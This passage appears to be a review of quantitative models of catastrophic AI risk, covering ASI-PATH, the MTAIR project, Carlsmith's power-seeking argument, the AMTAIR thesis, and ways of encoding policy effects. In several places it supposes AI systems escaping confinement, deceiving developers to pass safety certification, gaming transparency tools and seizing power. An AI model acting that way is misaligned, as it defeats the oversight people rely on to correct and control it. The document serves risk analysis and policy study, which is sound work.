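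Baum and colleagues inferred the probabilities from each man's writings, then weighted the two positions by how plausible they found each one.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not develop safe goals itself | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
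| **Catastrophe (product)** | **0.51** | **0.10** | | **0.25** |

Equal weights give 0.26, almost the same as the authors' own figure. Both calculations weight each condition separately, as if Bostrom being right about one point gave no reason to think he is right about another. Someone who thinks one of the two men is right about everything, but can't tell which, should instead average the two final results, which gives 0.31. Barrett and Baum warned in their chapter that merging experts' judgements can hide differences in their fundamental assumptions, and Bostrom and Goertzel differ in this way.

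Baum and colleagues made these estimates with little effort, to stimulate discussion, and thought some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also thought 0.25 was probably too high, because the calculation assumes that someone will build a seed AI, and they doubted this was certain.

Baum and colleagues then applied the model to confinement. In the 2016 diagram, confinement affects only the AI's escape, so strengthening it can only help. They pointed out that it might also make safe goals harder to achieve, because an isolated AI has less contact with people and so less chance to learn their values. Bostrom had proposed a single international project with its scientists cut off from the outside world. Goertzel thought an open project was safer, because contact with people would help keep the AI from going wrong.

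Baum and colleagues didn't estimate the size of either effect, but a hypothetical example shows how the disagreement affects the choice. Suppose strong confinement prevents a fifth of containment failures, but also causes failure in a fifth of the cases where people would otherwise have given the AI safe goals. With Bostrom's numbers, the risk falls from 51% to 42%, because people rarely succeed in giving the AI safe goals even without confinement. With Goertzel's, people succeed 60% of the time, and the risk rises from 10% to 10.4%. With the weighted numbers, it falls from 25% to 24%.

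Of the three disagreements, only the one about whether people can give an AI safe goals affects this choice. The probability that the AI develops safe goals on its own multiplies the risk by the same factor with or without strong confinement, and so does the initial probability that containment fails. Bostrom and Goertzel could leave both unresolved and still agree about confinement. They would also need to know how much isolation interferes with learning human values. Baum and colleagues thought the interference might be small if developers put a good record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement with the AI.

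## Policy levers in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The MTAIR project mapped several routes to catastrophe and the disputes about each, whereas ASI-PATH follows a single route. The MTAIR model also has a separate part for safety research.

The project grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) to help AI safety researchers find out where they disagreed. The diagram joined contested claims with arrows and left out premises that few people in the field disputed. One reader commented that all its hypotheses and approaches seemed to concern the technical side of the problem, so policy was largely missing from the start.

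Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the larger project, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded for its first year. Starting in July 2021, the team published a preliminary model in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. They built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing influence diagrams and calculating with them.

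The model centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information work that people do. The model consists of modules, each a smaller diagram with its own nodes and arrows.

| Part of the model | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What human evolution and similar cases suggest about timelines and takeoff |
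| Paths to HLMI | How and when HLMI arrives, given progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience |
| Takeoff | How fast capabilities and the economy grow around and after HLMI, and whether one project or many have it |
| Learned optimization | Whether training produces a system with an objective of its own |
| Safety agendas | Whether particular research programmes succeed in time |
| Failure modes | How HLMI could lead to an existential catastrophe |

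*Learned optimization* occurs when training, which searches for a model that scores well on an objective, produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the name "mesa-optimization" for this. The model's goal may differ from the one its developers trained for.

The model's main outputs are the probabilities of two groups of outcomes. In the first, one project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it disastrously. In the second, people lose control gradually or to many systems at once, with no single winner. This group includes a case the team called "Extreme Moloch", in which AI systems do what their users want but competition between those users destroys most of what people value.

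### When a research programme succeeds

The team's most detailed example of a safety agenda was **iterated distillation and amplification** (IDA), a training method that Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in 2018. It starts with an AI of roughly human ability. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of the AI on problems that neither could solve alone. Developers then train a new AI to match the group's performance by itself, which is called distillation. The person works with copies of the new AI in the next round. The hope is that the AI becomes far more capable while still doing what the person intends.

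*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, compares iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) to a program that learns to play Go. The program looks ahead to find better moves than its first guesses, then trains on the resulting games to improve those guesses. The survey says that both steps of IDA still need learning techniques that are advanced and safe enough.

In the MTAIR model, IDA research succeeds only if all of the following hold:

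- **The research finishes in time.** Researchers have a sufficient version of the method before HLMI arrives.
- **The method is competitive.** It isn't prohibitively expensive to train, it performs well enough when running, and a team of aligned AIs can reach any level of capability that a single AI could.
- **The method is outer aligned.** Any AI that does as well as possible on the training objective at least tries to do what its overseer intends.

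Funding affects the first condition. A node called "Investment effect", together with a random element, determines the year by which the research is sufficient. Another node, "Extra time", covers the possibility that people recognize HLMI is near, and new insight or resources speed up safety research in the remaining years. The model then compares the uncertain date for the research with the uncertain date for HLMI.

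In MTAIR, investment speeds up a research programme. The team described no effect of investment on whether iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is competitive or outer aligned, though a funder could pay for work on making the method cheaper to run. Barrett and Baum needed thirty arrows to represent support for safety research in ASI-PATH. MTAIR's treatment is much easier to fill in, but it can't be used to distinguish a grant that speeds up the whole programme from one that removes its weakest point.

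The team was also unsure what success at IDA would achieve. The method seems to address outer alignment, which concerns the training objective, but not necessarily inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system adopts that objective. The model covers much of inner alignment in its learned-optimization module. Partial success was hard to model too, because research that never produces a finished method may still help other programmes, and a node that records only success or failure can't represent that benefit.

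The team described an imaginary research programme to show what information they needed. With its current resources, the programme has a 5% chance of producing a viable method within five years and a 10% chance within twenty. With more money, the chances are 20% and 30%. A modeller could put these figures directly into a conditional probability table. The extra money adds 15 percentage points if the deadline is five years away and 20 if it is twenty.

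A researcher replied in the comments about his own work on brain-like AI, but gave no such figures. He thought the value of his programme depended mainly on whether developers reached HLMI by imitating the brain's learning algorithms, and much less on when they reached it. A member of the team agreed that calendar time may often be the wrong way to measure a research programme's prospects. In a diagram of the decision to fund such a programme, the node for the programme's usefulness needs an arrow from the *type* of HLMI as well as from its date.

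### From successful research to lower risk

A successful IDA programme makes HLMI **corrigible**, meaning that people can still correct it after building it. This makes it more likely that they can "correct course as we go", which is the name of the next module. If HLMI is not corrigible, people may still catch dangerous behaviour in time, but this is less likely if the system deceives them or its capabilities grow very quickly. Early AI systems might also save them by advancing safety research faster than capabilities.

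Misaligned HLMI then requires that someone builds HLMI, people can't correct course afterwards, and nobody has found a way to align it beforehand. The effect of a research improvement can shrink considerably along this chain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra funding raises the probability that IDA research finishes in time from 40% to 60%. Each of the three requirements for competitiveness has an 80% chance of holding, and outer alignment has a 60% chance, all independently.

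If IDA fails, HLMI is still corrigible a quarter of the time, by default or through other research. People correct course 90% of the time if HLMI is corrigible and 30% of the time if it isn't. Finally, suppose that HLMI is certain to arrive and that there is an independent 10% chance that someone aligns it beforehand.

| Event | Without extra funding | With extra funding | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
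| IDA research finishes in time | 40.0% | 60.0% | +20.0 |
| IDA research succeeds | 12.3% | 18.4% | +6.1 |
| HLMI is corrigible | 34.2% | 38.8% | +4.6 |
| People can correct course | 50.5% | 53.3% | +2.8 |
| HLMI is misaligned | 44.5% | 42.0% | −2.5 |

A gain of 20 points at the node that the funder influences lowers the probability of misaligned HLMI by only 2.5 points. Most of the effect disappears at the first step, because finishing in time is useless if the method is uncompetitive or badly aligned. If IDA were certain to be competitive and well aligned, the same funding would lower the probability by 8.1 points. A funder who doubts that IDA can compete should therefore care much less about how fast the research goes.

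The model also includes catastrophes that don't require misaligned HLMI. One is extreme Moloch, which better alignment research does nothing to prevent directly. In another, which is part of the failure-modes module, HLMI obeys its developers, and they use it to seize a decisive strategic advantage and cause an existential catastrophe themselves. Alignment research makes this kind of misuse more feasible and an AI takeover less likely. Its total effect depends on how likely such people are to lead the winning project, which *L* covers in the pause example.

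### Research that helps other research

IDA fits the module fairly well because it has a goal of its own. Foundational research was harder to fit. The team concentrated on the "highly reliable agent designs" programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought a theoretical understanding of how to build dependable AI agents. Researchers disagreed about the programme's value, and when the team tried to describe the dispute, they found that people also disagreed about what it was. The team published three possible versions, but the discussion that followed brought no consensus. As a stopgap, the model includes whether such designs are possible, how difficult they are, and whether researchers finish them before HLMI arrives. Success with these designs counts towards aligning HLMI before it arrives, whereas success at IDA helps people correct it afterwards.

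Transparency research, which includes interpretability, was the worst fit for a model in which each research programme has a largely separate path to success, because transparency tools may be most useful as parts of other methods. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives them a key role in several of the proposals, for different reasons. Someone overseeing an AI could use them to see how it reached an answer and then give better feedback in training. They might also reveal a dangerous system before release, giving developers a second attempt, or show designers why systems fail.

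Suppose three programmes each have an independent 10% chance of success, which gives a 27.1% chance that at least one succeeds. If better transparency tools raise each programme's chance to 15%, the combined chance rises to 38.6%. A modeller who enters transparency as a fourth programme and estimates its chance of solving alignment by itself could easily give it a probability near zero and miss the entire gain. The learned-optimization module included some nodes for using transparency to detect or prevent deception, but the team said the structure needed more work.

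With arrows from transparency to the other programmes, its weaknesses would also affect them. The team noted that transparency tools might not scale to much larger systems or transfer to the kind of system HLMI turns out to be, and that the AI under inspection might game them. Some people had a more serious concern, that using the tools to remove visible flaws would leave flaws that are harder to detect. If three programmes rely on the same tools, a failure of the tools would harm all three, so the calculation above could no longer treat the programmes as independent.

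### Where the choices would go

The safety-agenda nodes, such as "IDA research successful", are chance nodes, because a funder can make these events more likely but can't choose them. The nearest thing to a choice is investment. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, Analytica's undated case study, reasonably describes the green Investment node at the top of the map as the decision about what kind of research to fund. To rank research programmes, though, the diagram would also need a list of possible budgets, the effect of each budget on every programme, and something to maximize or minimize. The team's posts describe probabilities of failure as the outputs and leave the value of different investments for later analysis.

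In the failure-modes module, whether states, laws and norms stop a project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage is an uncertain event rather than a decision. The team also acknowledged that humanity might avoid misaligned HLMI by coordinating never to build HLMI, but said the model did not capture this possibility. Users therefore can't evaluate a permanent ban with the model, even though a ban would act on the first requirement for misaligned HLMI, which is that HLMI is built.

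A temporary pause would be easier to add. It would delay HLMI and so give the research programmes longer to finish, much as it raises *S* in the pause example. It might also change which project leads, and that matters for both decisive strategic advantage and misuse. A modeller could add a decision node with arrows to these parts of the model, and to hardware and safety research funding if the pause would affect them.

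But they would first have to deal with the non-causal arrows already there. The team warned that the model "is not a causal model per se". Analytica's case study, for example, shows part of the diagram where recent progress in machine learning is evidence that further gains in intelligence are easy. If someone added a cap on computing power that slows visible progress and left this arrow in place, the model would compute that the cap makes intelligence harder to improve, much as secrecy about incidents seemed to make alignment easier.

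The analogies module has the same problem on a larger scale, because arguments from human evolution, companies or states can only be evidence about HLMI. A modeller who wants to add policies could keep these arrows to set the initial probabilities, then make sure that none of them carries the effect of a decision.

The team listed other simplifications in the failure-modes module. Its logic was more binary than they thought justified, it ignored recovery from a temporary loss of control, and it left out the possibility that some HLMI systems are aligned and others aren't. These simplifications matter for policy too, since a government might spend heavily on recovery, or on using trustworthy systems to restrain the rest.

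### Why the team did not start with numbers

The first of the project's two stages was the map of hypotheses. In the second, experts would supply probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The software would then repeatedly draw random values from these to estimate the probability of each outcome. The team hoped this would let a funder see, for example, how the benefit of an alignment strategy changes if hardware improves faster than expected.

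The team thought the usual method, asking experts for these numbers straight away, would fail. Experts asked when HLMI will arrive may have different things in mind, so averaging their dates could combine answers to different questions. Some may reject the concept altogether. People also disagreed about what counts as a mesa-optimizer. Those who weren't already worried about mesa-optimization might be unable to give useful answers, which would bias the results towards those who were. The team also couldn't expect events to show soon who was right, as they do for many forecasting questions.

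The team began with pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology. A participant receives cards with AI safety terms and groups them however seems useful, explaining the reasons along the way. They can add cards for missing ideas or put copies of one card in several groups. An interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other experts would agree. Comparing the piles could reveal that two experts understand the problem differently before anyone asks them for a probability. For instance, an expert who groups transparency with IDA might want an arrow that the existing model lacks.

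At the time of the 2021 posts, the team had tried this only among themselves. Their only good way to summarize the results was long qualitative discussion, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to fill in tables for a large model.

Even so, later work gives some support for talking with experts before asking them for probabilities. The team had based the model's structure mainly on the literature and their own understanding, with feedback from other researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, noted that many ideas about AI risk exist only in people's heads and in conversation, and reported more opposition to the field's standard views than its author had expected. A model built from published arguments could miss such views, even if experts estimated its probabilities carefully.

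The team still wanted to add numbers eventually. They argued that people who choose between policies already act on implicit probabilities, and that writing these down makes them easier to examine. They planned to record experts' confidence as well as their best guesses, and to revise the model's structure based on the answers. For example, if an expert says that hardware progress depends on whether early AI speeds up economic growth, the model needs an arrow from growth to hardware.

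They also proposed adding **meta-uncertainties**, which are doubts about the model itself. Long-term forecasts may be unreliable, the team may have chosen poor analogies, or the model's structure may be wrong. A user who takes these doubts seriously would put less weight on the model's results. In the pause example, suppose the user gives the model half the weight and gives the other half to an estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe under either option. The risk becomes 13.38% for continuing and 12.94% for pausing. Pausing is still better, but its advantage halves from 0.88 to 0.44 percentage points. Doubt that applies equally to both options can't reverse the ranking by itself, but it can reduce the benefit of a pause until it no longer outweighs the drawbacks. Greater doubt about one option than the other could reverse the ranking.

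The second stage went slowly. In a forum comment, Englander wrote that the team hadn't yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presented the map with an initial software implementation "that can incorporate probability estimates", which describes a capability rather than results. Analytica's case study reported that Englander and two executives of Lumina, the company behind the software, were trying to quantify some elements of the forecasts and the effects of interventions. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) published a model with numbers in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, but took its starting structure from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

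## Later models with numbers: the 2023 Analytica model and AMTAIR

Two later models put numbers on how AI could lead to catastrophe, and both start from the argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power (such as science, persuasion or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He called these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold, and catastrophe requires all six to come true by 2070.

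| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 13.5% |
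| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but gave no new values for the individual premises. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 78% would produce 10%, and so would smaller increases in several premises. The six published values are therefore a set of estimates he no longer holds.

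He was also wary of the method because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they avoid very high probabilities, so a longer chain of premises tends to give a lower total probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound, and he thought he would add a percentage point or two for this. He wrote that he was not addressing which interventions could reduce the risk.

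### Why the chain can't rank policies

The total risk is the product of the six premises' probabilities, *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆, so a policy that cuts any one of them by a fraction *r* cuts *P* by the same fraction, as at the top of the ASI-PATH tree. Halving any one probability lowers the risk from 5.14% to 2.57%.

A policy that cuts the probability of premise 5 by 30% therefore reduces total risk more than one that cuts the probability of premise 2 by 20%, whatever Carlsmith's six numbers are, because the original probabilities cancel out of the comparison. A critic could think the total risk is a hundred times lower than Carlsmith does and still rank the policies in the same order, as long as the two agree about how far each policy would cut its premise. They would disagree only about whether any of the policies is worth the cost.

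The chain gives more guidance when cuts are in percentage points, but only if ten points are equally easy to remove from any premise. Taking ten points off premise 3 or premise 5 lowers the total to 3.85%, while taking ten points off premise 6 lowers it only to 4.60%, because ten points is a larger share of 40% than of 95%. Equal ease is again an assumption about effect sizes, and nothing in Carlsmith's argument supports it.

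The calculation also assumes that a policy affects only one premise. Suppose a government removes some incentives to build APS systems, which lowers premise 2 from 80% to 60%, but the developers who drop out are mostly the careful ones. If this raises premise 4 from 65% to 85%, the total falls only from 5.14% to 5.04%. The modeller has to add the effect on premise 4, because the chain does not show it.

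A model can begin to rank policies once it includes a route to catastrophe that bypasses one of the premises. Carlsmith noted that someone might build APS systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. Suppose such cases add half a percentage point, for a total of 5.64%. Halving the probability of premise 1 halves both routes, which brings the total to 2.82%. Halving the probability of premise 2 halves the main route but makes weak incentives three times as likely (60% instead of 20%). The other route therefore grows from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the total falls only to 4.07%. In this example, a policy that halves premise 1 reduces the risk more than one that halves premise 2.

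Carlsmith's probabilities also already include some expectations about policy. He gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected warnings, regulation and market pressure to make people respond. Suppose he thought there was a 30% chance that governments would require safety certification, and that certification would lower the probability of premise 4 to 40%. His overall estimate of 65% would then imply a probability of about 76% without certification. Choosing certification would therefore lower the probability from 76% to 40%, not from 65% to 40%. A modeller who adds a decision to a forecast must first remove the forecaster's guess about that decision.

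### Distributions in place of single numbers

Martin, Chrisman and Englander built their 2023 model in Analytica as part of the MTAIR project. Carlsmith's six probabilities appear as sliders on its front page, and users can replace them with their own or with estimates from researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where he worked. The reviewers' totals have a median of 9.15% but vary enormously, and some are missing because the reviewer was reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown.

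To represent this variation, the model treats the reviewers' answers to each question as draws from a wider population of experts. It converts the probabilities to log-odds, fits a bell curve and converts back, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. Then it repeatedly draws a value for each of the six premises and multiplies them together. Half of the products fall below 1%, and a tenth exceed 15%.

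The model's median of below 1% is surprisingly low, given that the median reviewer's own total is 9.15%. The model draws the six answers independently, but a reviewer who is pessimistic about one premise is probably pessimistic about others, as in the earlier comparison of Bostrom and Goertzel. Independent draws mix one reviewer's high answers with another's low ones, and a single low answer is enough to make the product small.

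The same effect appears when the user keeps Carlsmith's six estimates but becomes less sure of them. As uncertainty about all six increases together, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had made a similar calculation and found a lower risk. Martin and colleagues thought this reduction was an illusion, and a smaller example shows why.

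Suppose catastrophe requires two conditions, each with a 50% chance, so the risk is 25%. Now suppose each probability is either 10% or 90%, and we can't tell which. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median has fallen to 9%, but the mean is still 25%. A decision-maker who wants the probability of catastrophe needs the mean, and for independent estimates the mean of the product is the product of the means. So for a single choice made now, adding the distributions doesn't change the risk, but it shows how far the risk could move if someone learned more.

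The illusion reverses if *survival* needs both conditions. The median chance of survival then falls from 25% to 9%, and greater uncertainty seems to make catastrophe more likely. Martin and colleagues didn't think either framing was clearly right. They suggested comparing Carlsmith's chain with a model in which people survive only if technical alignment, deployment decisions and international coordination all go well.

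The framing matters for someone funding several policies. In a three-step chain to catastrophe with a 50% chance at each step, lowering one step to 25% cuts the risk by 6.25 percentage points. Lowering all three cuts it by 10.9 points, less than twice as much, so each policy makes the others less valuable. If survival instead needs three conditions with a 50% chance each, raising one to 75% also cuts the risk by 6.25 points, but raising all three cuts it by 29.7, so a funder who pays for only one gets about a fifth of the full reduction.

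### Outside views, and no decision node

The model also includes **outside-view** evidence, which compares the argument with a class of similar cases instead of examining its steps. For example, the idea that people would be building something like a second intelligent species raises the estimated risk, while the poor record of past predictions of doom lowers it. Martin and colleagues also mention "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to forget that people respond to warnings. Users rate how strongly these considerations point to catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's chain.

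When a user moves a slider to represent a policy, only the chain changes. The outside-view estimate stays the same unless the user changes it too, so the policy has a smaller effect on the combined figure, just as a fixed 15% estimate shrank the benefit of a pause in the earlier example.

Users can represent a policy in this model only by moving sliders. The article introducing the model describes inputs, weights and several probabilities of catastrophe, but no decision node, list of policies or utility node. Its introduction and conclusion both give estimating the value of mitigation policies as an advantage of building models, but the article doesn't estimate the value of any policy. The sensitivity analysis in the article varies confidence in all six premises together, so it doesn't show which premise a policymaker should act on.

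Martin and colleagues support their case for models with the example of a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of stalemate, they report, a model led 20 of 22 organizations to agree on a plan, which California then wrote into law. That model focused the discussion on people's objectives and options as well as their assumptions. The AI model so far covers only the assumptions, so the Santa Barbara case is better evidence of what the AI model might become than of what it does now.

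Research fellows who discussed the model in a workshop found that it left out some of the points where a policy would act. Several wanted to split premise 3 into the chance of building misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted the model to show whether developers detect misalignment, since detection would influence what developers deploy. A law requiring safety tests works mainly through detection, and Carlsmith's chain has no separate premise for it.

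### Extracting a network from a text

In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to automate the modelling with AMTAIR, a system that uses a large language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. Meyer estimated that the MTAIR team's manual approach took 200 to 400 hours of expert work per model, too slow for a field in which influential arguments appear every month.

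His first attempt asked for everything at once. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities bore no relation to the text, and repeated runs gave different structures. He then divided the work into stages:

1. The language model reads the text and writes its causes and effects as an indented outline, in a notation called ArgDown.
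2. A program turns the outline into questions. It asks for the probability of each event, and for its probability under every combination of its causes.
3. The language model answers the questions, and the program attaches the answers to the outline. Meyer calls the result BayesDown.
4. Standard software builds the network, calculates with it and draws an interactive diagram.

A person can check the outline before any numbers go in. This is useful, because a wrong arrow produces wrong questions.

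The third stage often goes beyond extraction. In the network for Carlsmith's argument, the decision to deploy a system depends on the incentives to build it and on whether the AI deceives people. With weak incentives, the probability of deployment is 0.60 if the AI deceives people and 0.30 if it doesn't. Neither figure is among Carlsmith's six estimates. The language model has instructions to *estimate* the probabilities, so a user may mistake a number from the software for Carlsmith's view.

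### The certification example

To evaluate a policy, a user changes the network and recalculates. Meyer appeals to Pearl's method of setting a variable from outside, but setting "deploy" to "withhold" would represent perfect enforcement and reduce the risk by this route to zero. His example instead changes a conditional probability, by requiring developers to obtain a safety certificate before deploying a system. He starts with a 0.7 probability that they deploy a misaligned system. Based on unnamed regulations in other fields, he estimates that certification would be 80–90% effective, and he lowers the probability to between 0.1 and 0.2. This reduces the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%.

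The thesis presents this as a way the policy might be evaluated and doesn't show the software producing the result. Meyer attributes the 0.7 to Carlsmith, but none of Carlsmith's six estimates is 0.7, and none of his premises covers that decision alone.

Meyer reports that certification might reduce risk by about 75%, but this adds almost nothing to his assumption that it would reduce deployment by that much. If catastrophe requires deployment, the risk falls from 5.1% to between 0.7% and 1.5%, in proportion to the chance of deployment. To judge whether certification works, we still need to know how often developers would evade it or get a certificate for a dangerous system.

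The extracted network could do better than this, because it includes deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of misaligned systems deceive their developers and have a 0.85 chance of deployment, while the others have a 0.60 chance, so the average chance is 0.70. Certification cuts deployment by 85% for the systems that don't deceive, but the deceptive ones pass the test. The average chance of deployment then falls to 0.39, and the risk to 2.9% if both kinds are equally dangerous once deployed. With an 85% cut for every system, the risk would have fallen to 0.8%. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance unless the systems were actively deceptive. The government could use a network that separates the two cases to help decide what the certificate must test for.

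### How far to trust the extraction

There is little evidence that AMTAIR's extraction is accurate. Two people experienced in formal logic independently mapped a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed closely about the causes and their connections, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. Meyer reports that AMTAIR generally found the same main causal chain in Carlsmith's argument as human readers did, and probabilities within the range of their interpretations. He does not report a measured accuracy, and he mentions 70–80% structural accuracy in the thesis only as a level at which the system could be useful.

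Meyer notes that readers could reasonably take the claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean any probability from 0.4 to 0.7. When two careful readers differ by 30 percentage points, an estimate that falls within their range has passed an easy test. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, choosing 0.4 instead of 0.7 lowers the result by 43%, as much as a fairly successful policy would.

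The thesis includes part of the extracted Carlsmith network, and its numbers are inconsistent. The network gives humanity's disempowerment a probability of 0.208. Disempowerment leads to catastrophe 95% of the time, and nothing else leads to it, so the risk of catastrophe should be about 20%, but the network lists it as 5%. In Carlsmith's chain, 20.8% is the product of the probabilities through premise 3. Disempowerment comes at premise 5, where the product is 5.4%, so the figure seems to have been assigned to the wrong event. Software that computed the risk from the 0.208 figure would overstate a policy's benefit in percentage points almost fourfold.

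The background chapter has a similar problem. It lists six values for Carlsmith that multiply to 6.4%, and its footnotes give a different six that multiply to 4.5%, although the stated total is about 5% in both places. A quick multiplication would catch all these errors.

In the thesis's *Discussion*, Meyer accepts that the system misses connections a human reader would infer. If someone writes that alignment may be possible but that economic incentives threaten it, the software might record two separate claims with no arrow between them. This omission is serious in a policy model because the missing arrow represents how a change in incentives would affect alignment.

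He also accepts that the causes of AI risk are correlated in ways the network may leave out. Research culture, for example, could affect both the pace of progress and spending on safety. He suggests adding such common causes as nodes, or calculating the risk under several assumptions about correlation to see whether the answer changes. His practical approach is to start by assuming independence and add correlations where they matter most. Under a heading for the results of adversarial testing, the chapter proposes tests but reports no results. Meyer considers the system suitable for research with expert supervision and urges caution about using it for fully automated analysis that nobody reviews.

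Language models have improved a great deal since he submitted the thesis in May 2025, so a new version would probably make fewer reading errors. Other researchers have worked on the two halves of the task separately. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) deals with finding the arrows, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) deals with filling in the tables.

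*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) compares methods for recovering a known causal graph. In one set of averaged results, a method driven by a language model produced graphs that differed from the correct one by about ten arrows. The best method, which combined a language model with statistical tests on data, differed by 4.8 arrows, and its counterpart without the language model differed by 5.4. The language model helped, but most of the accuracy came from the data. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes to test the arrows against, and a better extraction method would still yield only six probabilities from Carlsmith's report, none of them the effect of a policy.

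## Ways of writing an intervention's effect into a model

To add a policy to a model, a modeller has to decide which event the policy affects and how it changes that event's probability. Some published work covers only the first decision. For example, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps pathways from AI capabilities to harm and lists measures against different kinds of risk, such as customer checks against misuse, but deliberately doesn't quantify the risks.

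The second step needs an effect size and a rule for applying it, called an encoding here. The table lists five encodings and what a modeller must supply to use each one for three policies.

| Encoding | Formula | Interpretability funding | Compute limit | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New column in a probability table | *p*′ stated directly for each combination of other causes | Chance of detecting deception in each type of AI | Chance that a careful developer leads | Chance that safety research is adequate |
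| Risk multiplier | *p*′ = *m* × *p* | Share of undetected failures that remain | Share of dangerous training runs that still happen | Share of the original risk that remains |
| Odds multiplier | *p*′ = *mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*) | Change in the odds that safety research is too late | Change in the same odds | Change in the odds of catastrophe |
| Date shift | *P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t* − *D*) | Years by which safety methods arrive earlier (*D* is negative) | Years by which dangerous AI arrives later | Years by which dangerous AI arrives later |
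| Hazard multiplier | *P*′ = 1 − e^(−*mH*) | Fall in the yearly danger from systems in use | Fall in the yearly danger from training new ones | Yearly danger that remains during the pause |

Here *p* is the original probability, *p*′ is the probability under the policy, *m* is the multiplier, and *P*(*t*) is the probability that an event has happened by year *t*. **Hazard** is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet, and *H* is the total hazard over the whole period.

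A new column in the probability table is the most flexible encoding, because a modeller can write the result of any of the others into it. But a large table needs many new probabilities. A multiplier needs only one number, because the modeller assumes that the policy works in the same way whatever the other causes are.

That assumption is sometimes clearly wrong. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests letting companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress much more if AI were improving quickly than slowly. A single multiplier can't represent that difference, but a table with separate entries for fast and slow progress can.

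### What "cuts risk by 30%" means

Suppose someone reports that a policy cuts the risk of catastrophe by 30%. The result depends on what they multiply by 0.7.

| Original risk | Risk × 0.7 | Odds × 0.7 | Hazard × 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 86% | 80% |
| 50% | 35% | 41% | 38% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 7.1% |

The choice of reading hardly matters for an optimist who puts the risk at 10% before the policy. For a pessimist who puts it at 90%, the policy removes 27 percentage points of risk under the first reading and less than four under the second. Two pessimists with the same opinion of the policy could therefore disagree about whether it is worth having if they use different readings.

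The right reading depends on how the policy works. A risk multiplier fits a test that finds the fatal flaw in 30% of the systems that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. A hazard multiplier fits a policy that removes 30% of many separate opportunities for disaster. A 90% risk corresponds to an average of 2.3 disasters over the period. The policy reduces this average to 1.6, which still leaves an 80% chance of at least one disaster. An odds multiplier fits some contests between two processes, such as safety and capability research, when the policy changes the speed of one.

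The same problem arises with published figures. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the risk of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if development goes at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. That is a reduction of 47% in the risk, 78% in the odds or 63% in the total hazard. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25% would get a risk under the cap of 13%, 7% or 10%, depending on which reduction they applied.

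In the pause example, a pause raises the probability of adequate research from 0.6 to 0.7. The same effect can be written as reducing the probability of inadequate research by a quarter, or as multiplying the odds of adequate research by 1.56. The choice of encoding can change the recommendation for a pessimist who thinks the probability without a pause is only 0.2 but accepts the other numbers.

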